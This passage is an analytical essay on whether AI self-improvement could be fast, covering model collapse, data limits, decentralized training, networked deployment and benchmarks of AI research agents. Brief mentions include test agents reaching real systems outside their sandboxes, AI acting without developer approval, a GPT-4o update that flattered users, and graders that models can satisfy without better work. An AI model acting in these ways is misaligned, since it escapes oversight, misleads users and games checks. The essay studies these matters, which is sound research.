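Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether model collapse depends on discarding the original data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size to train the next model. In one version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the old stories with the new ones, and in the other they kept all the old stories and added the new ones.

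When new stories replaced old ones, errors grew from generation to generation in every model tested. By the eighth generation, one model was producing nonsense words such as "possibilitant". When the stories accumulated, errors stayed level or fell. The larger size of the accumulated collection does not fully explain this, because models trained on equally large collections of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

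A simple statistical model explains the difference. Each generation adds some random error. If its output replaces all earlier data, the full error passes to the next generation. If the data accumulates instead, the newest batch is a tenth of the total by the tenth generation, so it adds about a hundredth as much squared error as it would if it replaced the earlier data. The table shows how the errors add up, taking the first model's squared error as 1.

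| Generation | New data replaces old | Larger and larger synthetic sets replace old | New data added to old (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.64 |

In a similar test with pictures of faces, accumulation slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and later generations lost details such as glasses.

Other researchers are more pessimistic. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) holds the total amount of data fixed and finds that mixing in real data generally doesn't prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026), which reviews this work, reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress.

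The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether errors keep growing over many generations. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data. A series of models could avoid runaway errors and still be worse than a model trained only on real data. *Position* (2025), which discusses what "model collapse" means, says that keeping a constant share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but not necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data protects sufficiently well-behaved models but not all models.

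Model collapse is therefore a weak argument against self-improvement in mathematics or programming. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on everything their models wrote, good or bad. By contrast, a company that keeps only the programs that run, or the proofs a computer accepts, adds information the model didn't have before. The problem is more serious in fields where answers can't be checked reliably. Accumulating data may stop a model from getting worse there, but self-improvement requires each model to be better than the last.

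### Why some fields give quick feedback

How fast an AI can learn from its own attempts depends on how long each attempt takes, how much it costs and how much luck affects the result. A computer can test a short program in seconds, thousands of copies can run at once, and a failure usually harms nobody.

Biological data takes longer to produce because cells, animals and patients take time to respond. Researchers might have to wait 60 years to learn whether a drug slows ageing. Self-driving cars had a similar problem. A case study that Transformer describes found that developers used a process similar to AlphaZero's, but it took decades instead of hours, partly because safety limited how quickly each version could learn on the road.

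In business management, results are slow to arrive and also depend partly on luck. If one strategy succeeds 50% of the time and another succeeds 55% of the time, it takes about 1,600 trials of each to have a good chance of telling them apart. An AI could run 3,200 trials of two programming methods in an afternoon, but nobody can start 3,200 similar companies and wait several years to see which ones survive.

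Even in programming, a quick check can miss what people care about. Reed cites a finding that software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the AI-written changes that an automatic grader accepted. A model trained against such a grader may learn to satisfy it without writing better software. Reed's title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

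AI research falls somewhere between programming and management in how quickly results can be checked. An AI can quickly find out whether a change makes training code faster. But it may take a three-month training run to show whether an idea works at full scale, and even longer to show whether a research programme was worth starting.

### How many examples a learner needs

Slow feedback would matter less if AI could learn from fewer examples. People have far more of this ability, called sample efficiency, than today's models do. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, or roughly 50,000 to a million times as many. A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars have needed vastly more.

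Evolution might account for some of this gap, since it shaped the brains people are born with. But Patel points out that the human genome takes up about 3 gigabytes, while a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Evolution may have found a good way to learn, but the genome is too small to store the equivalent of a trained model.

Making models bigger wouldn't close the gap either. A standard formula for a model's prediction error is

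L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants. When a developer divides compute efficiently between the two, the terms for parameters and data are about the same size. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so the data term could roughly double without raising the total error. With β at about 0.28, that would cut the data requirement by a factor of around ten. To match people, models would need to learn in a different way.

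Companies can tolerate this inefficiency for common work because they train a model once and then use it billions of times. The inefficiency matters more when there are few examples to learn from, as with a research technique invented last week.

### Davidson's argument

Davidson accepts that a shortage of data could delay full automation of AI research. There is plenty of data on how people write code, but very little on how they choose a good research project. The essay is mainly about what would happen after full automation, during a software intelligence explosion.

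It starts from the point when a company's AI systems, working without people, could make as much research progress as its human researchers could without recent AI. These systems would be much faster and more numerous than the researchers but would still need far more examples to learn something new.

**Software progress doesn't require a growing supply of data.** By definition, it reduces the data needed for a given capability, and companies can reuse the same data in many experiments. Davidson is therefore least worried about the quantity of data.

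**AI researchers could invent a more efficient learner.** The human brain shows that one is possible. Davidson argues that learning methods carry over to new fields much better than trained models do, so a method developed on computer tasks could also work in the real world. For example, AlphaZero used the same learning method to master chess and Go, although a network trained only on chess can't play Go. Similarly, the human brain evolved for life on the savanna, but people now use it to do physics. AI researchers could also test a new method on many unrelated computer tasks, and on a few real-world ones, before relying on it.

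A learner like this would need only modest amounts of new data. If 1,000 people in a given job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. Davidson thinks the harder problem may be persuading companies to share the data.

**Data will be harder to improve beyond human level.** Developers now improve their data by filtering out bad text, paying experts and building training tasks from complex software that people have written. These methods all rely on existing skill. Once AI is better than the best people, it will have to make better examples than any it has seen. One way is to let a model think about a problem for a long time, then train the next model to reach the same answer quickly. Davidson calls the point where AI must make such examples the human-quality ceiling, and expects progress to slow there but not stop.

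**New techniques will have no human literature.** Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and pieces of code, as well as from the paper that introduced it. If AI invents an equally important technique, no such material will exist for it. A model might be as good as people at today's AI research and then fall behind them on its own inventions. It could write millions of examples to train its successor, but that would take time and compute. Davidson calls this the paradigm tax.

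Together, the last two problems would make an intelligence explosion slower. Davidson would be surprised if they more than doubled its length.

### Whether progress would still accelerate

That conclusion depends on data problems slowing every step by about the same proportion. Forethought gives an example in which AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If data problems make each step 50% longer, the steps take six months and one and a half months, so the second still takes a quarter as long as the first.

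This reasoning is correct if the delay multiplies the length of every step by the same number. It fails if the delay is a fixed amount of time or grows from step to step. The table applies each possibility to Chan and colleagues' example, in which each doubling of software efficiency takes 76% as long as the one before.

| Cost of data | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine |
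|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 2 weeks | 17 months |
| Makes every doubling 50% longer | 6.8 months | 2.3 months | 3 weeks | 26 months |
| Adds one month to every doubling | 5.5 months | 2.5 months | 6 weeks | 26 months |
| Starts at zero, then makes each doubling 40% longer relative to the no-cost case than the one before | 4.5 months | 5.8 months | 7.4 months | 4.4 years |

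If every doubling requires a month of data collection, no doubling can take less than a month, however capable the AI researchers become. This delay hardly matters at first, when doublings take much longer, but it eventually makes up most of the time each doubling takes. Such a delay could arise if each new generation of AI needed fresh records of people at work or results from a laboratory.

Extra work that grows with each doubling can reverse the acceleration. In this example, progress stops accelerating if the extra work grows by more than about 32% per doubling, because 0.76 × 1.32 is about 1. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, growth of just over 3% per doubling would cancel the acceleration, because at the simulation's median values each doubling takes about 97% as long as the last.

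Costs could grow for several reasons. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* observes that each further task is becoming more expensive for developers to solve. Above human level, a model might have to think longer and longer to improve its data by the same amount. New techniques also build on one another, so human writing would explain most of what an AI needed to understand its first invention but much less of what it needed to understand its tenth.

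Any improvement in sample efficiency would also make the next new technique easier to teach, and Davidson expects the paradigm tax to disappear once AI learns about as efficiently as people do. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the human-quality ceiling, past progress already includes that slowdown, and growth models that extend past trends would underestimate later progress. Davidson considers this possible but thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely.

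Nobody has measured how these costs change from one generation of models to the next. Some evidence may already exist in fields where training data is close to the level of the best human experts. Davidson thinks it is plausible that software progress has not slowed in those fields. If it has not, the ceiling is probably a small obstacle.

### Skills that leave no record

Reed raises a different objection in an essay published four months before Davidson's, arguing that the necessary data doesn't exist for most tasks, so even a more efficient learner would have nothing to learn from. The internet contains a great deal of advice about negotiating or running a company, but almost no complete records of people doing either. Training a model on this advice is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Code is unusual because the text available for training is the work itself.

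Reed doesn't think simulations can supply the missing data. AI researchers who had never seen a task done well would not know whether their simulation of it was accurate. Some information doesn't exist until people act, such as what customers will choose when they see a new product. Reed concludes that AI would have to work in the real economy to become good at most things, so a data centre full of AI researchers could not become superintelligent in every field on its own.

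Davidson responds to this kind of argument by saying that AI could develop a fast way of learning first and gather real-world data afterwards. Reed doubts that AI researchers could tell a good learning method from a bad one without testing it on a wide range of real problems. They disagree most about fields such as business and politics. An intelligence explosion in AI research alone could begin whichever of them is right about those fields.

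But Reed also thinks missing data would slow AI research itself. This research requires many skills besides programming, including designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running huge computing clusters, and much of that knowledge exists only in people's heads. According to Transformer, Reed thinks companies would need months of recordings just to begin capturing it, the first attempt would probably fail, and delays like this could add several years. Davidson expects a shorter wait because AI companies can watch their own researchers at work, see where their AI systems go wrong and build training tasks to correct those mistakes.

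## Connected devices and networked deployment

An AI company can record how its own researchers work. Records of most other work would have to come from outside, over the networks that connect the world's computers, phones and machines. Connected devices could help AI improve itself in five ways:

- They could supply data.
- They could supply computing power.
- They could let AI act outside the data centre.
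- They could let a new version reach every user at once.
- They could let copies of an AI share what they learn.

These differ greatly in how much they could speed up AI research.

### People and machines online

About 6.3 billion people, or 76% of the world's population, use the internet in 2026, according to the United Nations agency for digital technologies (ITU, 2026). That is an upper limit on how many people could be using AI agents. Internet use is 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income countries. 5G mobile networks cover 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income countries.

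Connected machines outnumber people. The "internet of things" consists of objects with a network connection, such as meters, sensors and vehicles. Ericsson's *IoT connections outlook* puts the number of these connections at 22.3 billion at the end of 2025 and forecasts 47.1 billion by the end of 2031. IoT Analytics, a market research company, gives a similar figure of 21.1 billion for the end of 2025, with businesses accounting for 45%.

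These totals include many simple devices that send small amounts of data and have to run for years on a battery. They don't show how much computing the devices can do, or whether an AI developer could get permission to use them.

### Data from connected devices

A large fleet of devices can quickly collect examples of rare events. Suppose a road hazard occurs once in every 10 million kilometres of driving. A car that covers 15,000 kilometres a year would encounter it about once in 670 years, but a million such cars would together encounter it about 1,500 times a year. The carmaker could train one driving model on all the recordings and send the new version to every car.

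A fleet doesn't remove the safety limits that slowed the development of self-driving cars, and more devices can't make slow events happen sooner. A million soil sensors could cover a whole country, but they would still need a full season to record one harvest.

AI research needs little data from connected devices, because an AI agent can test its changes to code without outside sensors. Such data matters more for the fields where Reed thinks records are missing, such as running a business. It could widen the range of things a self-improving AI is good at, but would probably do little to speed up the first rounds of improvement.

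### Why training needs fast connections

In ordinary training, many groups of chips work on different data at the same time. They combine their adjustments to the model's parameters after every step, and none can start the next until the exchange is finished.

For a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, one exchange is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time it takes depends on the connection:

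| Connection | Speed | Time for one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| A common type of mobile-network device, uploading | 5 megabits per second | 37 days |
| Typical home internet, uploading | 60 megabits per second | 3 days |
| Faster home or office line | 100 megabits per second | 44 hours |
| Long-distance link between data centres | 5 gigabits per second | 53 minutes |
| One fast link inside a data centre | 400 gigabits per second | 40 seconds |

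Data centres reduce the last figure further by using many links at once. A phone couldn't take part, since 2 terabytes is more than eight years of mobile data for an average subscription in a high-income country.

A training run needs many of these exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 as an example, which has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 updates. Over home connections, each update would take about eight days, and the whole run about 5,000 years.

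### Training with fewer exchanges

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a way round this problem in 2023. They called it DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, such as 500.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved from where they started.
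4. The sites average these changes and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site receives the updated model and starts again.

With M sites, the simplest version of the update is

θ_new = θ_old + η × (1/M) × Σ(θ_m − θ_old)

where θ_old is the shared model at the start of the round, θ_m is the copy that site m has trained, and η sets the size of the update. If η is 1, the new model is just the average of all the copies. DiLoCo gets better results by also carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates.

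Exchanging parameters once every 500 steps reduces the traffic 500-fold. Epoch AI reports only a small loss in quality, but the loss grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. Nobody has tested the method with anywhere near 10,000 sites, but if that pattern continued, that many sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

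Later versions send less data in each exchange. Streaming DiLoCo sends the parameters in portions while training continues, and rounds each number to four bits. SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. It saves the remaining changes and adds them to later updates. This makes each update more than 146 times smaller. With this compression, a trillion-parameter update would take about 36 minutes to upload over a 100-megabit line, compared with 44 hours in the table. Each site would also have to download every other site's update.

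### The largest models trained over the internet

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a model with 72 billion parameters. It was the largest model trained in this way when they published it in March. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run without approval. At least 70 participants joined over the run, and an average of 17 contributed to each round.

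Open participation means a stranger could submit a useless or harmful update. The organisers' software therefore tested a sample of the updates in each round to see whether they improved the model's predictions. It also checked whether an update helped more on the participant's own share of the data than on other data, which exposes people who copy someone else's work.

Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, so their chips were training for 94.5% of the time. For INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet, the figure was about 82%. Lidin and colleagues assume an upload speed of at most 110 megabits per second, but this doesn't fit their other figures. After compression, an update for a model of this size is about 2 gigabytes, which would take more than two minutes to upload at that speed, so the real connections were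 probably faster.

The table compares the three largest of these models with Llama 2, which Meta trained in the ordinary way in 2023. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and guessing gives a score of about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Calculations | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
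| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B is about as good as Llama 2 on this test, though the two models were trained on different data. So training over the internet can produce a respectable model, but its performance is similar to that of the leading open models of almost three years earlier. In late 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest internet training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4, then one of the largest models. The compute used for Covenant-72B is still in that range.

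It also didn't run on home computers. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are made for data centres.

### Spare computers and data centres

The best evidence on how much computing power volunteers can provide comes from Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined at the time. Epoch AI puts the useful training speed of Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta data centre at about 3 × 10²⁰ calculations per second, more than a hundred times the peak speed of Folding@home, the largest volunteer network in history.

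The raw computing power of all consumer devices is probably much larger. A billion phones, each contributing a trillion calculations per second day and night, would together be about three times as fast as Fairwater Atlanta. But it would take 250 phones with 8 gigabytes of memory each to store one copy of a trillion-parameter model. Those phones would have to pass intermediate results to one another over mobile networks for every token, and they would have to stay charged and switched on.

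Some work is easier to divide, such as the attempts that a model makes in reinforcement learning, which can each run on a different machine. For INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, the company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines in different places. The machines making attempts used four times as much compute as the ones updating the model. They could work from a version that was a few steps out of date, so they didn't have to wait for each update. But every machine still needs new versions regularly. At two bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 85 minutes to download over a 100-megabit line, while a trillion-parameter model takes almost two days.

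The compute used in the largest training runs over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, internet runs would catch up after about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that volunteers and small companies can gather enough chips for this. Based on Folding@home and the Bitcoin network, it estimates that today's training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger, and it considers them unlikely to catch up this decade.

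Consumer devices are therefore a weak source of computing power for fast self-improvement. A superintelligence might find better ways to use them, but it would have to overcome limits on memory, connection speed and access, while the chips in data centres are ready to use.

### One company, several data centres

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes training by volunteers over the internet from training by one large company across several distant sites. The company's task is much easier because it owns the chips, trusts every site and can pay for fast connections.

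Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, a new version of DiLoCo. Groups of chips no longer wait for one another, and if one group fails, the others continue. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to groups that have processed more data, and sends back the result.

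If each chip fails once a year on average, a training run with 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds. In a simulation of such a run, ordinary training that could drop failed chips and continue did useful work only 58% of the time. Dividing the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 88%, which means about 50% more training from the same chips.

In tests with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, the method produced models about as good as those from ordinary training. These models are small by current standards, and the largest runs used thousands of real chips, not a million. The method can also combine different generations of chips and add spare chips during a run. In one test, raising the number of groups from 4 to 16 for part of the run cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training.

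Connecting data centres could therefore ease the power and construction limits of a single site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites, which would use about eight times as much power as the largest data centre does today. Epoch AI expects companies to build sites of several gigawatts first. Connecting sites would give one developer more compute for self-improvement, but it would shorten each round of training only if the developer used the extra chips for that purpose.

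### How copies share what they learn

Copies of an AI can share what they learn most easily by writing it down. An AI agent's day of research, at 500,000 tokens, is roughly 2 megabytes of text, which a 100-megabit-per-second line can send in less than a fifth of a second. The limit on sharing is how much each copy can read. If millions of copies were doing research, each would need summaries or a search system to find the few results relevant to its own work.

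The main way to turn the separate experience of many copies of a model into shared ability is to train one model on their attempts. Unlike notes, this changes the model's parameters, but each update needs a training run.

A developer could also train the copies separately and then merge them. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes how researchers combine the parameters of several versions of a model, each trained on different data or for a different purpose, into one model. The merged model should have the skills of all of them. But changes that help with one skill can interfere with another, so averaging the parameters of a model that is good at programming and one that is good at biology doesn't reliably produce a model that is good at both.

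Merging is closely related to federated learning, an older method that DiLoCo derives from. In federated learning, a company sends a small model to many phones. Each phone trains the model on its owner's data and returns only the changes to the model, which the company averages into a new model. Google has used this method to improve word suggestions on phone keyboards without collecting what people type.

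This shows that deployed copies can learn from private data and pool the results. But a keyboard model has to be small enough to train on a phone while it charges, and predicting the next word is a much narrower task than research. The method is most useful when the data can't leave the device. An AI company can see the work of its own AI systems that do research, so it doesn't need to train them separately on different devices.

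### Learning from users

A company with many users can compare two versions of a model by giving each version to a different group. If about half of all conversations go well, the number needed in each group for a good chance of detecting a difference is roughly 4/d², where d is the size of the difference as a fraction:

| Difference in success rate | Conversations needed for each version |
|---|---|
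| 5 percentage points | 1,600 |
| 1 percentage point | 40,000 |
| 0.1 percentage points | 4 million |

A service with 10 million conversations a day could detect even the smallest of these differences within a day, while a laboratory that had to recruit volunteers would probably never detect it. Live comparisons are therefore good at finding small improvements in what users respond to.

Users may respond to qualities other than the ones a company wants to improve. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people. Small live comparisons had suggested that users liked the update, but the company withdrew it within days. Most users also don't ask a model to do frontier AI research, so a company can learn little from their reactions about whether the model has become a better researcher. It can test that directly by giving the model research problems, without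 releasing it.

### Acting through the network

AI agents can already use software, websites and remote computers. Chan and colleagues report that in 2026, AI agents under test reached real systems outside the environments their developers had set up for them. The connections an AI would need to act widely, with or without its developer's approval, therefore exist.

How much network access helps self-improvement depends on which devices it reaches. Access to a computing cluster is very useful, as Claude's repair of the crashing training jobs at Anthropic showed. But few of the 22.3 billion connected things in Ericsson's count could help with an AI experiment. An electricity meter, for example, is useless for designing a better model.

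Connections would matter more for research that needs the physical world. An AI could order materials, control laboratory equipment and hire people to do work that machines can't. It could do this at any hour and in many places at once. But each experiment would take just as long, and someone would first have to build and connect the equipment.

### How quickly a new version can spread

Delivering a finished model over a network is much easier than training one over it, because each server needs only one transfer. Suppose a company has 100,000 servers with 400-gigabit links, and one of them holds a new trillion-parameter model. It sends a copy to a second server in 40 seconds. If every server with a copy then sends one to another server, the number of copies doubles every 40 seconds, and all the servers have the model in about 11 minutes. Loading and checking the files would add time, but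 the whole process could still take less than a day.

Users send text to a data centre and receive text back without downloading the model, so a phone with a slow connection can use the new version as soon as the servers run it.

Companies usually take longer than this to release a model because they test it first and may offer it to a few customers before everyone else. These delays affect the public more than the company's own research, because companies usually use new AI systems internally first. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside knowing.

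### Why availability is not adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades. A company can make a new model available to everyone at once, but people still have to change their habits and organisations have to change how they work. Electric motors took decades to make factories much more productive, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise production. Organisations have further reasons to move slowly in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can be dangerous.

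This is a strong argument about the wider economy. A hospital can't safely replace its procedures every time a model improves, and most businesses don't have the staff or the records to redesign their work around AI every few months.

But a software intelligence explosion doesn't need hospitals or most businesses to adopt AI. The companies that build the AI are the first to use it, and they know the technology, own the computers and have a strong commercial reason to adopt each new version quickly. At Anthropic, for example, the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent to over 80% in 16 months, according to figures that Chan and colleagues cite.

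Slow adoption could still hold back AI research indirectly. AI companies need money from customers and investors to buy chips. If customers take ten years to find valuable uses for AI, investors may stop paying for larger data centres. Companies would also gather fewer records of how people do work outside AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore applies more to hardware growth and progress in other fields than to a rapid series of software improvements on existing chips.

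### A round of improvement inside one data centre

Suppose an AI company automated all of its research, then cut off its largest data centre from the rest of the world for six months. The AIs doing the research could still write code, run experiments, make synthetic data and train a new model. They could test it on problems whose answers a computer can check, copy it to every server and start the next round. All the fast connections needed for this work would be inside the building.

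They would lose access to new research from other companies, live tests on users and any experiment that needed a laboratory. These losses would matter little for making training code more efficient, but much more for designing drugs or running a business. The company would also earn nothing from that data centre, which it could more easily afford for six months than for six years.

Disconnecting a data centre would immediately disrupt a training run spread over several sites. If that data centre held a quarter of the chips, the AI researchers there would have only that quarter to use, and their next model would take four times as long to train or have to be smaller.

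## Experiments in which AI systems do AI research

Cutting a data centre off for six months would achieve little unless the AI systems inside it were good at research. Since 2024, researchers have tested how good AI systems are at research by giving them real research tasks. Most of these experiments measure how well an AI does one piece of work, but the claim that self-improvement could be fast depends on an improved AI also being better at making the next improvement.

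### The test for recursive gain

Suppose an AI has a week to improve a standard system and raises the system's score from 50 to 55. The AI then rewrites its own code. If the new version is better at programming problems, that is an ordinary gain. To test whether the gain is recursive, researchers would have to give the new version the same starting system, time and computing budget. If it raises the score from 50 to 57, it is better than the original AI at improving systems.

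In symbols, let G(I) be the average gain that improver I makes from a fixed starting point with a fixed budget. The gain is recursive if

G(I₁) > G(I₀)

where I₀ is the old version and I₁ is the version it produced. For progress to accelerate, later versions must keep passing this test by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which growth models express as r above 1.

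If the budgets are unequal, the new version might do better only because it used more resources. Researchers also need to test it on problems that weren't used to choose it, and to repeat the runs enough times to rule out luck. Few experiments meet all these conditions. Most of the evidence is about an earlier question, whether AI can do the research at all.

### AI against human researchers

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, was one of the first careful comparisons of AI agents and human experts at AI research. Wijk and colleagues gave both the same seven tasks, such as making a piece of code for AI chips run faster. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per attempt, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice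 as high as the agents. The agents tested ideas quickly but gained less from extra time than the experts did.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a larger task: post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small pretrained model, a test on which to improve the model's score, internet access and ten hours with one H100 chip, but no starter code or training data. Pairing four such models with seven tests gave 28 different jobs.

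In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a model better at programming. Its first training run used about 203,000 examples and timed out after almost six hours. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file and trained again. After nine hours and 20 minutes, the model's score had risen from 0% to 37%. The agent's use of Claude cost less than $5.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2% across all the jobs. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions post-trained by their developers scored 51.1%, so the agent closed about a third of the gap. Even this fraction overstates what the agent achieved, because an untrained model scores 18.1% if its prompt contains a few worked examples, so much of the gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right format.

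Scores have risen quickly since then. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported results for newer agents on Qwen3-4B, one of the four pretrained models. The table compares the scores of two of these agents with that of the developer's own post-trained version.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using software functions | 93.5% | 47.0% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 51.5% | 82.2% |
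| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Programming | 56.1% | 29.0% | 70.1% |
| Health advice | 27.5% | 32.6% | 29.6% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 37.2% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 30.8% | 44.8% |

The untrained model averaged 4.5%, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed about four-fifths of the gap. This is a large improvement on the March result, though the two aren't exactly comparable because the March figure covers four pretrained models and the new figure covers only one.

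The agents had ten hours of chip time, while developers use thousands for post-training. But an agent could prepare a separate model for each test, while the developer's version has to be good at everything at once, which helps explain how agents could beat the developer's version at using software functions.

The agents also tried very few new methods. In the March experiments, every agent relied mainly on training the model with examples of good answers. Only the Claude agents used reinforcement learning, and only as a second stage. The agents spent most of their effort on choosing data and adjusting settings. They applied known methods competently, but a long series of improvements would probably need new ones.

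There is less evidence about whether agents can find new methods. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Rank and colleagues reported that in a 2025 benchmark based on it, the best agents, even with hints, recovered only 46% of the speedup that people had achieved.

A more recent experiment at Anthropic had a better result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents were asked to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. All ten could be measured, so the agents could find out whether a method worked. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about problems that nobody yet knows how to measure.

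Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. One accepted paper shows that an AI system can do all of this, but not how often it succeeds or how useful the results are.

### How long a task AI can complete

All these tests have a fixed set of tasks, which makes it hard to compare progress over several years. METR therefore measures a model by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. This differs from how long the model works, because AI agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people do.

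METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, then gives each AI agent six attempts at every task. It fits a curve to the results, which has the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and s controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is eight hours and s is 1. The model then has a 50% chance of completing an eight-hour task, an 80% chance with a two-hour task and a 20% chance with a 32-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is two hours.

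The curve shows an average, and results vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would help only with the last group.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) reported that the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when METR introduced the measure, and that this horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a larger set of tasks, which lowered the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

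By then the tasks were becoming too easy. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a new set of tasks that includes much longer ones and some that a computer can't score. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. These two figures are consistent, since going from 50 minutes to 40 hours in the 20 months between METR's first paper and the update takes between five and six doublings.

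The human times in the new set are mostly estimates, because paying enough people to spend a week or more on each task is expensive. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in human times could matter in the earlier data. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend is therefore more reliable than any single horizon, though it could still be wrong if more skilled people did the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

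Each doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, studied the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best AI systems had passed this easy stretch by early 2025. Forecasting models such as Tadepalli's, which use the trend to estimate how fast AI takes over human work, should rely mainly on the doublings since then.

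METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, have clear instructions and mostly use automatic scoring. METR counts a task as two hours long if a new employee or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do it in two hours.

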